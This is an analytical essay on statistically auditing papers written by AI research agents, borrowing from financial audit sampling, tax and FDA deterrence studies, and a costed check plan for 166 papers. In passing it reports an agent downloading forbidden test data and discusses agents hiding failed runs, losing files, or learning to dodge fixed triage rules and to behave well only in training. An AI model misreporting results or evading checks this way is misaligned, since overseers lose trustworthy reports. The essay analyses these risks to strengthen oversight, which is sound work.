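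The published rates can't show whether the audits changed, because the inspectors judging them may have changed too. Giving the current inspectors some old audits, without telling them the earlier verdicts, would help separate the two effects. Anyone who checks agent-written papers over several years could do the same with a fixed set of papers containing known faults.

### Testing every entry with software

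Software can now run some tests on every entry in a ledger. It can recalculate each invoice, match each payment to an order and a delivery, or find entries made at unusual hours. This removes the uncertainty due to sampling, but not other sources of error. Even if every invoice matches a delivery note, some of the notes may be forged, and a test of recorded sales won't find unrecorded ones.

Testing everything can also produce more exceptions than people can investigate. If software finds a mismatch in 0.5% of a million payments, an auditor who spends ten minutes on each of the 5,000 exceptions will need 833 hours. Some exceptions will be harmless, such as a delivery that arrived a day late.

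In 2024 the PCAOB amended its standards on audit evidence and responses to risk so that they cover this kind of technology-assisted analysis. The amendments apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. An auditor who uses software to pick out items for investigation has to consider whether those items are misstatements and whether they indicate a weak control or a risk the auditor had overlooked, even if the total looks correct.

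A checker can similarly run ReAgent's static stage on every paper's repository as a first-pass check, although many of its flags will be false alarms. Deep checks still require sampling, because each one needs new training runs.

### From ledgers to machine-learning claims

The same ideas apply to claims if a checker can find a counterpart for each part of the audit.

| In a company's accounts | In machine-learning research |
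|---|---|
| Recorded value of an entry | What depends on the claim, such as planned compute or a decision to deploy a model |
| Tolerable misstatement | The most spending that the user can accept losing on false claims |
| Inherent risk | How easily the claim could be wrong, for example because the gain is small or the baseline had few tuning trials |
| Controls | Logs the agent can't edit, test data it can't read, and an analysis plan fixed in advance |
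| Comparisons of totals and trends | First-pass checks of text, code and stored results |
| Tests of individual entries | Deep checks |
| Percentage by which an invoice is too high | Share of the claimed gain that disappears |

Suppose a company plans to spend $1 million on work that builds on 61 claims, and can accept up to $100,000 of that spending being based on false claims. One claim supports $400,000 of the spending, ten support $40,000 each and fifty support $4,000 each. With a factor of 3.0, the interval is $33,333 and there are 30 selection points. The 11 largest claims each support more spending than the interval, so the checker tests all of them. Each small claim has a 12% chance of selection, so the checker also tests about six of those.

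The company therefore runs about 17 deep checks instead of 61. If it drew 17 claims with equal probability, it would have a 28% chance of checking the most important one.

A control reduces only the risk of errors it can prevent. A locked test set stops an agent from choosing its best run by test score, but it doesn't prevent badly tuned baselines, so control risk for that fault stays at 100%. Suppose the locked set reduced control risk for test-score selection to 10%. Under the model, with the 5% tolerance from the ledger example, a checker would then need 14 checks for test-score selection and 60 for badly tuned baselines. A single sample covering both faults would need 60 checks.

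The agent must also be unable to bypass the control. DiscoveryAgent downloaded test data despite instructions not to, so blocking access is more reliable than an instruction alone.

### Claims have no agreed value

The amount of an invoice is already recorded in a company's books, but someone has to estimate how much depends on a claim. Different readers will give different estimates, and the right estimate can change quickly. A minor result may become important a year later, when a large training run adopts the method. Sampling by value can never select a claim valued at zero, so the checker should give every claim some minimum value above zero.

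Values can also overlap. Suppose a $400,000 deployment depends on three claims being true. Assigning the full amount to each claim makes the total $1.2 million, three times the sum at stake. Assigning a third to each keeps the total right but understates the damage a single false claim could do, since it could waste the whole $400,000.

Whoever assigns the values can influence the selection. A company that overstates an invoice makes the auditor more likely to examine it. An agent could make its weakest claims less likely to be checked by labelling them as minor, so the checker or the person relying on the research should set the values. If they set the values badly, each claim still has a known probability of selection, but the upper limit describes the wrong amount of money.

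Partial errors are also harder to interpret. For example, at least 90% of the training speedup claimed for the optimizer MARS disappeared when the optimizers being compared were tuned equally. A user who switched to MARS might still benefit, but could lose money if the switch was expensive. The projected error measures how much a claim overstated its result, so it gives only a rough idea of the harm.

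### Omitted runs and missing files

Sampling by value is good at finding overstated entries but bad at finding understated ones. In the $10 million account, an invoice recorded at $100,000 has a 60% chance of selection. If the clerk enters the same invoice as $500, the chance falls to 0.3%, and if the clerk leaves it out, to zero.

Under AS 2315, an auditor looking for omissions has to sample from a source that would include the omitted items. To find unrecorded sales, for example, the auditor samples shipping documents and traces them to the sales ledger. A checker looking for unreported failed runs should likewise start from the GPU provider's bill or the cluster's job list, then look for each run in the paper. If an agent paid for 13 runs and reported three, it has to account for the other ten. For FARS, a checker could sample from all the project identifiers and ask what happened to the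 projects that never became papers.

When an auditor can't examine a selected entry, the PCAOB suggests asking whether the conclusion would change if the entry were wrong. If it would, the auditor has to look for other evidence. In a test of controls, the auditor should ordinarily count the missing item as a failure. Applying this stricter rule to research would prevent an agent from improving its pass rate by losing its files. It would also fail many honest papers, since about half of AutoSOTA's repositories lacked files that an audit needs.

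### When the verdict is uncertain

An auditor can often confirm what a customer owes by reading a contract or writing to the customer. But a deep check of a machine-learning claim usually ends in a statistical test, which sometimes rejects a true claim. If the sample allows no errors, one such rejection is enough to fail it.

Suppose a checker tests 60 selection points, all on different claims, and every claim is true. If the test has 80% power, it fails to confirm about 12 of them. If each failure counts as a complete error, the factor for 12 errors at 95% confidence is about 19.4, so the upper limit on error is 19.4 / 60, or 32% of the total value, instead of the 5% it would be with no failures. Even if only 5% of true claims fail, the checker can expect three failures and an upper limit of 13%.

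Auditors treat a wrongly rejected account mainly as a waste of time, because the extra work that follows usually corrects the mistake. A checker can likewise retest the 12 failed claims with new seeds, and at the same power this would leave two or three unconfirmed. But the second test needs as many runs as the first and gives any false claim another chance to pass.

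## Random audits as a deterrent: simulated laboratories, tax and strategic agents

In the sampling plans so far, the number of false claims is fixed before checking begins. But authors who expect an audit may take more care, so a few audits could prevent more errors than they find. How well this works depends on what authors gain by taking less care and what they lose if an audit exposes them.

### When cheating stops paying

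Suppose an author gains g by cheating, for example by leaving a baseline untuned and reporting a false lead. The checker audits a share a of papers, and an audit detects the cheating with probability d. If that happens, the author loses the gain and also pays a penalty F. The expected payoff from cheating is therefore

(1 − a × d) × g − a × d × F.

Cheating doesn't pay when this is zero or less, which rearranges to

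a × d × (g + F) ≥ g.

With an audit rate of 2% and a detection rate of 80%, a cheat has a 1.6% chance of being caught. To deter cheating, the penalty must be at least (1/0.016 − 1) × g, or about 62 times the gain g. The table gives the smallest sufficient penalty for other rates, as a multiple of the gain.

| Audit rate | Penalty if audits detect 80% | Penalty if audits detect 40% |
|---|---|---|
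| 2% | 61.5 | 124 |
| 10% | 11.5 | 24 |
| 25% | 4 | 9 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 4 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 1.5 |

False alarms further raise the penalty needed to deter cheating, because honest authors are sometimes penalized too, which reduces their gain from honesty. If audits wrongly accuse a share f of the honest authors they check, the penalty must be at least g × (1 − a × d) / (a × (d − f)). With the error rates of ReAgent's static stage (82% detection and 24% false alarms) and a 2% audit rate, that is 85 times the gain, compared with 60 times without false alarms. At that penalty, honest authors would lose an average of 0.4 × g per paper.

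The condition applies to an author who knows the audit rate and cares only about average outcomes. A much smaller penalty might deter a cautious author. Even a larger one may not deter an author who doubts that the audits will happen.

### A hundred competing laboratories

Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018) simulated 100 laboratories in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality* to see how few audits might maintain standards. They adapted a model by Smaldino and McElreath in which competition rewards careless work.

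Each lab has an effort level e between 1 and 100. In each cycle it takes on a new hypothesis with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e), so labs with higher effort start fewer projects. One hypothesis in ten is true, and every lab recognises a true one 80% of the time. A lab accepts a false hypothesis with probability 0.8 / (1 + 0.2 × e). This false-positive probability is 5% at an effort of 75, where all labs start, and 67% at the minimum effort of 1.

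Labs earn credit for every positive finding, true or false. By these formulas, a lab with an effort of 1 produces almost nine times as many positive findings as a lab with an effort of 75. In each cycle, an older lab closes and a productive one gains a "child" that copies its effort, occasionally with a small random change. Low effort therefore spreads until nearly every lab is at the minimum. Barnett and colleagues call this process the competitive spiral.

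They then added audits. At regular intervals, auditors examine the full record of one random lab with at least 50 papers and no previous audit. The auditors know the lab's true false-positive probability and close the lab if it is in the worst third. Each audit also raises the effort of the lab and its parent and child labs by 5, on the assumption that the related labs worry they could be next. Audits covered 0.59% of papers when held every 150 cycles, 1.35% when held every 75 cycles, and 1.94% when held every 50 cycles. The table shows how many of 500 simulations avoided the spiral in each case.

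| Cycles between audits | Assumed rise in effort | Labs closed | Simulations that avoided the spiral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | None | None | 0.2% |
| 150 | 5 | Worst third | 18.0% |
| 75 | 5 | Worst third | 71.4% |
| 50 | 5 | Worst third | 95.0% |
| 75 | None | Worst third | 0.4% |
| 75 | 1 | Worst third | 100% |
| 75 | 10 | Worst third | 9.3% |
| 75 | 5 | None | 90.0% |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the assumed rise in effort. Without it, audits and closures saved two simulations out of 500, compared with one when there were no audits. Closing labs made the results worse. A rise of 10 also did badly, because the labs that reacted published so much less that careless competitors overtook them. The simulation shows what fear of an audit could achieve, but it can't show that audits would cause that fear, because no lab in it decides whether to cheat.

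The reaction of related labs seems to matter most. According to the paper's table, 42.6% of simulations avoided the spiral when only the related labs increased their effort, compared with 5.3% when only the audited lab did. A sentence in the results contradicts this, stating that the audited lab's increase helped more. The table is more plausible, since a lab can have several related labs, and their role is also emphasized in the discussion.

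Audits preserved good standards but did not raise poor ones. When all labs started with an effort of 50 or 10, they never escaped the spiral in any simulation, and Barnett and colleagues concede that real research may already be in that position.

The paper's abstract also reports that false positives fell from 30.2 to 12.3 per 100 papers. This result comes from an experiment with an audit every 200 cycles, separate from the one that audited 1.94% of papers, although the abstract gives the two results close together. In the 200-cycle experiment, auditors counted visible mistakes, which appeared in a quarter of the papers with a false positive, and an audit was assumed to raise effort by 1 in the audited lab and by 0.5 in its relatives. About 53% of simulations avoided the spiral. Results ranged from 12.3 to 41.5 false positives without audits and from 4.2 to 34.9 with them.

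Barnett and colleagues estimate that auditing 1.94% of papers would cost $169 per published paper, or $15.9 million a year for the 94,000 papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health. This estimate looks ten times too high. They assume one auditor for every ten audited papers, employed for a month on a salary of $105,000 a year, which comes to $875 per audited paper and $17 per published paper. Their total works out at about $8,700 per audited paper, roughly a month's salary, so they may have charged a month of work to each paper. These audits would not rerun experiments, so a deep check could cost more.

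Their conference abstract, *Association of Random Audits of Researchers With Improved Overall Quality of Research*, repeats the 1.94%, 95% and $169 figures and the assumption of ten papers a month. It describes the removed labs as those with false-positive rates in the "bottom third", whereas in the paper, the labs removed are those with the highest rates. "Bottom" probably means worst here.

### Evidence from tax returns

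*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) tested deterrence on a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authorities thoroughly audited a random half and left the other half unaudited. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income. Because both were assigned at random, this is good evidence that audits change behaviour.

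Neither had any effect on income that employers or banks had already reported to the authorities. There was little evasion to deter, since the working-paper version, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, puts evasion at 0.3% for such income and 37% for self-reported income. About 95% of income was reported by third parties, so the overall rate was around 2%. The closest equivalent in machine learning is a log that the cluster or evaluation server keeps and the agent can't edit. If the Danish pattern carries over, such logs would prevent far more misreporting than occasional audits of records that the agent writes itself.

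Less thorough audits can deter more per dollar. In the US, a face-to-face tax audit costs $6,418 on average and a postal audit costs $564, according to Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025). The tax authority can therefore audit 11 people by post for the price of one face-to-face audit. The deterrence condition depends only on the product a × d, so postal audits deter more per dollar if they detect at least 9% as much cheating as face-to-face audits do. First-pass checks of papers can deter more per dollar for the same reason, but only for faults that leave a trace in the files.

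### Clinical trials and the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began auditing the data of clinical researchers in 1977. In *Much Needs to Be Done to Reduce Inappropriate Research Practices*, Glick reports that serious deficiencies fell from 12% of trials to 6% by 1989, and attributes the fall to the audits. He also reports that deficiencies in cancer trials fell markedly in the seven years after researchers began auditing each other's trials. He estimates that audits across all US research would cost 1% of spending and cut questionable practices from 10–20% of research to 5–10%, saving $5 to $10 for each dollar spent.

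The fall is probably more than chance. FDA officials quoted in Pink Sheet's *FDA CONDUCTED 316 INVESTIGATIONS OF CLINICAL RESEARCHERS IN 1989* gave an average of 200 to 250 routine data audits a year. If each percentage comes from a single year of that size, a change this large would arise by luck about 2.5% of the time. But it's weak evidence of deterrence for several reasons:

- No group of trials went without audits, so better training or closer supervision by drug companies could have produced the same fall.
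- The FDA could bar researchers it caught, which would lower the rate even if nobody else became more careful.
- The inspectors may have changed their standards. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes that the FDA reorganised the inspection division in late 1987.
- The rate depends on the definition of a deficiency. O'Leary (2015), in *Policing Research Misconduct*, cites FDA audits from 1977 to 1990 that found flaws in 10 to 20% of studies but serious misconduct in about 2%.

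Glick had also campaigned for data audits for forty years. The FDA has continued the programme on a large scale, with 9,481 inspections between 1977 and 2009, 88% of them data audits (*U.S. Food and Drug Administration inspections of clinical investigators*, 2014). *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes* (McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney, 2025) counts another 2,836 routine inspections from 2017 to 2023. These supported decisions on applications to market drugs, so they aren't a random sample of trials.

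Researchers may also lose little when an inspection finds violations. *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015) examined 78 publications from trials in which the FDA had found significant violations. Three mentioned the problems, and no journal later published a correction or retraction that acknowledged them. An author who cares mainly about the publication record would then face almost no penalty, and no audit rate would deter that author unless detection were perfect and the author also lost the gain from the violation.

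### The objection to auditing laboratory records

When the US Congress suggested random audits of laboratory records, the microbiologist Bernard Davis urged scientists to resist. He argues in *Fraud* that science rests on communal trust and that nobody had shown a substantial increase in fraud. He thought a vindictive congressional investigation of what he considered a normal error had inflamed the debate. Government inspectors who can't tell error from fraud could do a lot of harm to honest researchers.

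Random audits are also useful because they would measure how common fraud is. Davis acknowledges that they could replace impressions with facts. The Scientist's *Random Audits Of Raw Data?* reports that Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, doubted that fraud was common but wanted data. Complaints can't supply such data because they cover only the cases that somebody reports. In 174 such case files, a federal office found misconduct in fewer than 20, with 56 investigations still under way, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Responsible Science* (1992).

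Other scientists, as in the cancer trials, could do the auditing instead of government inspectors. Barnett and colleagues propose paying experienced researchers to look for poor practice rather than fraud. They expect resistance, and warn that a report rating a lab as average could damage it in a profession that demands excellence.

The objection about trust is weaker for research agents. An agent has no colleagues' goodwill to lose, and a checker can copy its files without interrupting its work. False accusations would still hurt the people who run the agent.

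### An optimal policy for applicants who may lie

If some lies pay better than others, auditing every claim at the same rate is wasteful. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, work out how to spread the audits. Their "agents" are people who apply for benefits or credit, not AI systems. Each applicant qualifies for a certain payment but may claim a higher one. The agency announces an audit probability for each level of claim. A false claim for a payment of pay(k) is then worth, on average,

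pay(k) − p(k) × pen(k),

where p(k) is the audit probability and pen(k) is the penalty.

In one of their examples, half the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. The penalty for falsely claiming 2 is 4, and an audit costs the agency 1. If the audit probability is p, a false claim is worth 2 − 4p on average and an honest one is worth 1, so lying is worse than honesty once p exceeds 25%. The deterrence condition gives the same threshold when the gain is 1, the further loss is 3 and detection is perfect.

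The agency's payoff jumps just above the 25% threshold. At exactly 25%, applicants do equally well whether or not they lie, and in the model they do whatever is worst for the agency, whose payoff is 0.25 per applicant. Just above 25%, everybody is honest and the payoff is almost 1.875. The best policy is therefore to audit at a rate slightly above the threshold, since higher rates only add audit costs.

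With more levels, the agency picks a value u for the best lie and sets

p(k) = (pay(k) − u) / pen(k)

for all the higher claims. Applicants whose honest payment exceeds u tell the truth, and those below it lie. For payments of 1, 2 and 3 and a penalty of 10, setting u just below 1 keeps everyone honest. The agency then audits about 20% of claims for 3, 10% of claims for 2 and almost none for 1. If audits are expensive, it may choose a higher u and tolerate some lying. Doubling every penalty would let it halve every audit rate.

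A limited budget creates another threshold. If 100 applicants in the first example all claim the higher payment, 25 audits give each of them a 25% chance of being audited, which is too low to deter lying. With 26 audits, lying is no longer profitable, and only 50 applicants claim the higher payment. The agency then runs only about 13 audits, but it must be able to afford 26. An auditor with a fixed budget faces the same problem. As agents write more papers, the audit rate falls gradually, but once it drops below the threshold, every author may start cheating.

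Das and colleagues assume that audits detect every lie and never accuse an honest applicant, that applicants know the audit probabilities, and that the agency keeps its word. If audits detected only 80% of lies, the threshold in the two-payment example would rise from 25% to 31%.

### Who bears the penalty when an agent cheats

An audit result can affect a language model's later behaviour through training or through selection, when a developer chooses which version of an agent to keep. If the developer never uses the result, it can't deter the model.

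In reinforcement learning, the gain and the penalty become rewards. Even if honesty earns more on average, rare penalties are a poor training signal. At a 2% audit rate and 80% detection, there is a 36% chance that none of 64 cheating attempts is penalised, so training rewards all of them. Developers also sometimes clip or rescale extreme rewards, which would shrink a penalty of 62 times the gain. Auditing every training task is more practical, because a penalty of a quarter of the gain is then enough. But if the agent can tell training tasks from real work, it may learn to be careful only in training.

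Selecting agents by their audit results can fail in the same way as closing labs did in the simulation if developers also reward agents for producing more positive results. A developer has one advantage over a research funder because it can replace every copy of an agent at once. One audit that exposes a faulty evaluation script could improve all later papers, though by correction rather than deterrence.

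Simply telling an agent about audits might also change its behaviour. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* checked fewer lines when the experimenter stated a lower error rate, so agents can respond to a number in their instructions, although they don't always follow instructions.

Otherwise, the penalty falls on the developer or operator, who can lose money, customers or access to a conference. The more the honest work would have cost, the larger the penalty has to be. An operator who skips the 30 one-hour training runs of a fair comparison saves about $49 at the *ReproBAIT* price, so at the 2% audit rate a penalty of about $3,000 would remove the incentive. Skipping the $2,400 evaluation on The Well would require a penalty of almost $148,000. If the operator gains $1,000 by cheating and has only a $10,000 deposit to lose, the audit rate has to be at least 11%.

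A conference could penalize cheating heavily without a fine by withdrawing all of an operator's papers after one confirmed case. An operator who cheats on one of 100 papers risks losing the other 99. At a 2% audit rate, that is enough to deter cheating if each paper is worth at least 0.62 times the gain from cheating. But if a deep check wrongly fails 5% of sound papers, an honest operator would have about a 10% chance of losing all 100, so the conference should repeat a failed check with new seeds before acting on it.

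### Penalties can favour errors that are harder to find

An audit penalises only the errors it detects. Suppose two kinds of cheating bring the same gain, but audits detect one 80% of the time and the other 10% of the time. At a 2% audit rate, a penalty of 61.5 times the gain reduces the average gain from the first kind to zero. The second kind still yields 87.5% of the original gain on average, so an author who wants to cheat would do better to switch to it. An agent can make the same switch without intending to deceive, because training or selection can favour whichever habits escape the penalty.

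Audits can then find fewer faults even though just as many papers have them. If 20% of papers have the easily detected fault and another 20% have the harder one to detect, audits find faults in 18% of all papers. If all the cheats switch to the harder one, 40% of papers still have a fault, but audits find faults in only 4% of all papers.

The policy of Das and colleagues suggests a partial remedy, which is to make every kind of cheating equally unprofitable. If audits detect one fault 80% of the time and another only 10% of the time, a 2% audit rate deters the first as well as a 16% rate deters the second. A better test for the second fault would reduce the number of audits needed. Both approaches require the auditor to know about the fault, and detection rates measured on planted errors may be too high once agents have adapted to the audit.

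Developers can also keep some checks out of training and selection. For example, they could penalise an agent for mismatches between its paper and its logs, but use random deep checks with retuned baselines only to measure how many claims are false. If mismatches become rarer but as many claims fail the deep checks, the agent has learned to pass the audit without becoming more reliable. This works only if nobody uses the deep checks to choose between versions of the agent, since that would make them another test to pass.

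## A costed audit plan for 166 papers

An organisation that has paid for a batch of agent-written papers has to decide how many deep checks to buy and which papers to spend them on. If deep checks take far less money than the papers did, it can check everything. If they take more, it has to choose between catching as many flawed papers as possible and measuring how many there are. The total cost follows from a short formula:

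audit overhead = first-pass cost share + audit rate × r.

Overhead is the cost of checking the papers as a share of the cost of generating them. If a first pass costs 0.5% of the generation budget, and a tenth of the papers get a deep check that costs three times as much as generating the paper (r = 3), the overhead is 0.5% + 10% × 3, or 30.5%.

### Assumptions

The table sets out a batch the size of the FARS run.

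| Quantity | Assumed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Generation cost | $1,120 per paper, $185,920 in total | The FARS average |
| Flawed papers | 46 of 166 (28%) | Integrity flags from the FARS reviewers |
| Price of a deep check | r × $1,120, the same for every paper | Simplification |
| Accuracy of a deep check | Always right | Simplification |
| Price of a first pass | $6 per paper, or 0.5% of the generation cost | Assumed price of a static repository audit |
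| First-pass flags | 82% of flawed papers and 24% of sound ones | ReAgent's static stage |

Some of these assumptions are optimistic. When ReAgent ran experiments, its verdicts agreed with those of Shen and colleagues on 87 of 96 repositories, so deep checks can also be wrong. ReAgent's error rates come from one research system, AutoSOTA, and cover only mismatches between text and code.

At r = 0.1, a deep check costs $112. That pays for about 45 GPU-hours at $2.50 each, more than the optimizer study's final AdamW search took on its smallest model. At r = 3, a deep check costs $3,360, somewhat more than fully evaluating one architecture on The Well.

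### Four designs compared

The mixed design in the next table runs a first pass on every paper, then deep-checks a random half of the flagged papers and a random tenth of the others. The columns for r give the overhead.

| Design | Deep checks | r = 0.1 | r = 1 | r = 3 | Flawed papers found | Flawed papers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 166 | 10% | 100% | 300% | 46 | 0 |
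| Random tenth | 17 | 1.0% | 10% | 31% | 5 | 41 |
| All flagged papers | 66 | 4.5% | 40% | 120% | 38 | 8 |
| Mixed | 43 | 3.1% | 26% | 78% | 20 | 26 |

At r = 0.1, checking all 166 papers costs about $18,600, slightly less than 17 checks at r = 1, so there is little reason to sample. At r = 3, checking them all costs $558,000, three times as much as the research.

Auditing the random tenth (17 papers) costs $57,000 at r = 3 and finds about five flawed papers. If five of the 17 are flawed, the share in the whole batch could be roughly 11% to 55%.

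Checking every flagged paper finds 38 of the 46 flawed ones, at less than half the cost per flawed paper found. About eight of the 100 papers that the first pass didn't flag are also flawed. The checker can rely on that estimate only if ReAgent's error rates hold for this batch, because the design never tests an unflagged paper.

That could be a serious mistake. Suppose half of the flawed papers have a weak baseline that leaves no trace in the files, so the first pass flags them no more often than sound papers. It then flags about 52 papers, and deep checks find 24 flawed ones and miss 22. The overhead falls from 120% to 95%. The checker sees fewer flags and fewer confirmed faults, even though the batch has as many flawed papers as before.

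### Recovering the error rate from a mixed sample

In the mixed design, about 20 of the 43 deep-checked papers are flawed. That rate of 47% is far above the true 28% because the checker tested half of the flagged papers but only a tenth of the others. Weighting each checked paper by the inverse of its selection probability corrects for this, so a flagged paper counts as two papers and an unflagged paper counts as ten.

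| First-pass result | Papers | Deep checks | Weight | Flawed in the sample | Estimated flawed papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 66 | 33 | 2 | 19 | 38 |
| Passed | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 166 | 43 | | 20 | 48 |

The estimate is 48 flawed papers, or 29%. The weights work because a flawed paper with selection probability p adds 1/p to the total when the checker selects it and nothing otherwise. On average it adds p × 1/p = 1, whatever the value of p. A useless first pass would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it. The method requires only that every paper have a known, nonzero chance of selection, so checking only flagged papers can't produce an unbiased estimate.

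Statisticians call this two-phase sampling. *Weighted likelihood estimation under two-phase sampling* (2011) traces it to Jerzy Neyman's work on surveys and describes it as a way to reduce cost. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) summarises two later results that apply directly to audits. In 1970 Tenenbein estimated a proportion by using a fallible classifier on a large sample and an exact one on part of it, and chose both sample sizes to balance cost against precision. In 1983 Begg and Greenes showed that if researchers verify cases selectively after a screening test, their results will be biased unless the analysis accounts for that selection.

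If the first phase is also a sample, the selection probabilities of the two phases multiply, as in *Using Model-Assisted Calibration Methods to Improve Efficiency of Regression Analyses* (2023). For example, if a checker can run the first pass on only a fifth of a very large batch and then deep-checks half of the flagged papers, each deep-checked paper has a selection probability of 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/10 and a weight of 10.

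Large weights make the estimate unstable. There is a 42% chance that none of the ten papers drawn from those that passed is flawed, in which case the estimate drops to 38 papers (23%). If two are flawed, it rises to 58 (35%). The 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points. A simple random sample of 43 papers would have nearly the same margin but would find only 12 flawed papers instead of 20.

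If the checker instead runs 23 checks on flagged papers and 20 on the others, the margin shrinks to about 9 points, but the checks find only 15 flawed papers.

### Why some checks have to stay random

An agent or its developer can learn a fixed triage rule. If the rule sends every paper with fewer than five seeds to a deep check, an agent can avoid triggering it by running five seeds, while still leaving the baseline untuned. As with penalties, training or selection can produce this behaviour without anyone intending it.

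In the worst case, the first pass can't distinguish flawed papers from sound ones. It flags only 24% of each, or 39 papers, and deep checks on those find 11 flawed ones. The other 35 flawed papers are among the 127 that pass. A checker who tests only flagged papers would see confirmed faults fall from 38 to 11 and might conclude that the agent had improved. Checking 13 of the passed papers at random would give about a 98% chance of finding at least one of the 35.

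Financial regulators use unpredictability for the same reason. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2301*, auditors should vary some of their procedures unpredictably from year to year. In a speech reported by the finance magazine CFO, PCAOB board member Jeanette Franzel said random selection might raise audit quality by making the regulator's own inspections harder to predict, though there was no evidence that firms could already predict them. According to Whitehouse (2015), the PCAOB's chairman, James Doty, asked whether some randomisation could also help the board infer how widespread audit deficiencies were.

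Tax records allow a direct test of how much choosing a small share of audits at random helps. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year to estimate unpaid tax, and separately audits returns that look likely to owe money. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, simulated ways of combining the two kinds of audit, using data from the random audits from 2006 to 2014. Each method chose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000 and estimated the average underpayment across the full set.

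| Selection method | Tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimate between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| The same, with about a tenth chosen at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Random, weighted towards risky returns | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Fully random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment found the most tax, though its lead over the next two methods was within the margin of error. Its estimate of overall underpayment was badly biased, and making about a tenth of the selections random reduced that bias by more than half. The third method groups returns by predicted risk, samples the risky groups more often and applies inverse-probability weights. This removes the bias in theory, but the estimates vary twice as much between runs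 as those from a fully random sample, so a single estimate can still be far off. A more cautious setting reduced the spread to 24.5% and still found 3.2 times as much tax as random selection.

Random audits also burden honest taxpayers. About 53% of the fully random audits led to an adjustment of less than $200, compared with 37% of those the model selected. Similarly, in the plan for 166 papers, the mixed design uses roughly nine deep checks out of ten on sound papers that had passed.

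### Ranking papers for review

A checker who doesn't have the budget to test all 66 flagged papers needs to decide which ones matter most. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* makes a similar selection from the first 103 FARS papers. It plots each paper by novelty and by an automated reviewer's score, and recommends papers above the median on both for expert review. The novelty score is the average of 1/frequency over a paper's keywords, so a keyword that appears in one paper counts as 1 and a keyword that appears in 20 counts as 0.05.

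The tool seems better suited to finding promising papers than wrong ones. Unusual keywords don't show that anyone will rely on a result, and about three-quarters of the papers scored between 5 and 6, so the scores are of little use for ranking them. It does not validate claims, and domain experts have not yet evaluated it.

Human ratings track integrity problems much more closely. According to Tang and colleagues, 43.5% of the FARS reviews that gave a rating of 0 also flagged a violation, compared with 2% of those that gave a 6. But the same reviewer provided both the rating and the flag after examining the files, so the rating can't be used to find problems before that work is done. A paper with good ratings can also have a violation. One paper, on choosing which layers of a language model should keep full attention, received two 6s and a 4, but one of its three reviewers raised concerns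 about its files.

Another approach is to rank papers by the work that depends on them. Analemma did a simple version of this. Before it submitted a small subset of the FARS papers to a public preprint archive, people checked the facts and citations in those papers and whether the text matched the files.

IFP's *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025) puts numbers on the idea for biomedical research. IFP, the Institute for Progress, is an American think tank. It estimates the return on a replication as

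return = chance of overturning the finding × later work saved × cost per paper / cost of replication.

If we measure the later work saved in papers' worth of effort, the cost per paper divided by the cost of replication is 1/r. IFP assumes that a replication costs $75,000 and an average paper $300,000, so r is 0.25. A return above 1 means the money does more good in replication than in new research. The table converts IFP's three examples to the higher ratios used for the FARS batch.

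| Paper, three years after publication | Chance of being overturned | Return at r = 0.25 | Return at r = 1 | Return at r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, 50 expected citations | 11% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Influential, 200 expected citations | 20% | 1.36 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Very influential and doubted, 600 expected citations | 33% | 7.77 | 1.94 | 0.65 |

At r = 3, even the very influential paper isn't worth replicating by this measure. Waiting until six years after publication also lowers that paper's return, from 1.36 to 0.71, because by then researchers have already done much of the work that a failed replication could have prevented.

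IFP estimates that 5 to 10% of papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health would be worth the cost of replicating. Replicating the 7% with a return above 1.5 would cost $675 million a year. The overhead formula gives about the same result, since 7% × 0.25 is 1.75%, or about $680 million of the $39 billion spent on research. These figures depend on rough estimates of how citations influence later work and how much a failed replication reduces citations. They may also apply poorly to agents' papers, because a $1,120 paper can mislead people working on a project that costs far more.

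An audit can use a ranking and still select at random. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lets an auditor draw transactions with probabilities based on their value, or on value multiplied by predicted error if the prediction is known to be accurate. After each check, the auditor updates an interval for the total error and stops once the interval is narrow enough. The interval remains valid whenever the auditor stops.

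With 100 claims of equal value and a tolerance of 5%, a checker who works through them in a fixed order has to test about 95, since every untested claim might be wrong. Random selection lets the checker infer something about the untested claims, and so stop much earlier. If nobody knows how accurate the predictions are, the method of Shekhar and colleagues samples by value alone and uses the predictions only to narrow the interval. The results of completed checks determine how much weight the predictions get. In simulated accounts, the predictions saved many checks if they were good, but almost none if they were poor.

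### Cutting the bill

At r = 3, deep-checking all flagged papers costs about $223,000. The table shows how much three changes could reduce this cost. The estimates assume that a person spends an hour on each flagged paper, at $75 an hour, and correctly clears 20 of the 28 false alarms. They also assume that checking in stages then cuts the cost of each deep check by a third.

| Plan | Deep checks | Total cost | Overhead | Flawed papers found |
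|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-check all flagged papers | 66 | $222,800 | 120% | 38 |
| Have a person review the flags first | 46 | $160,500 | 86% | 38 |
| Also check in stages and stop early | 46 | $109,000 | 59% | 38 |
| Also keep only the half with the most work depending on them | 23 | $57,500 | 31% | 19 |

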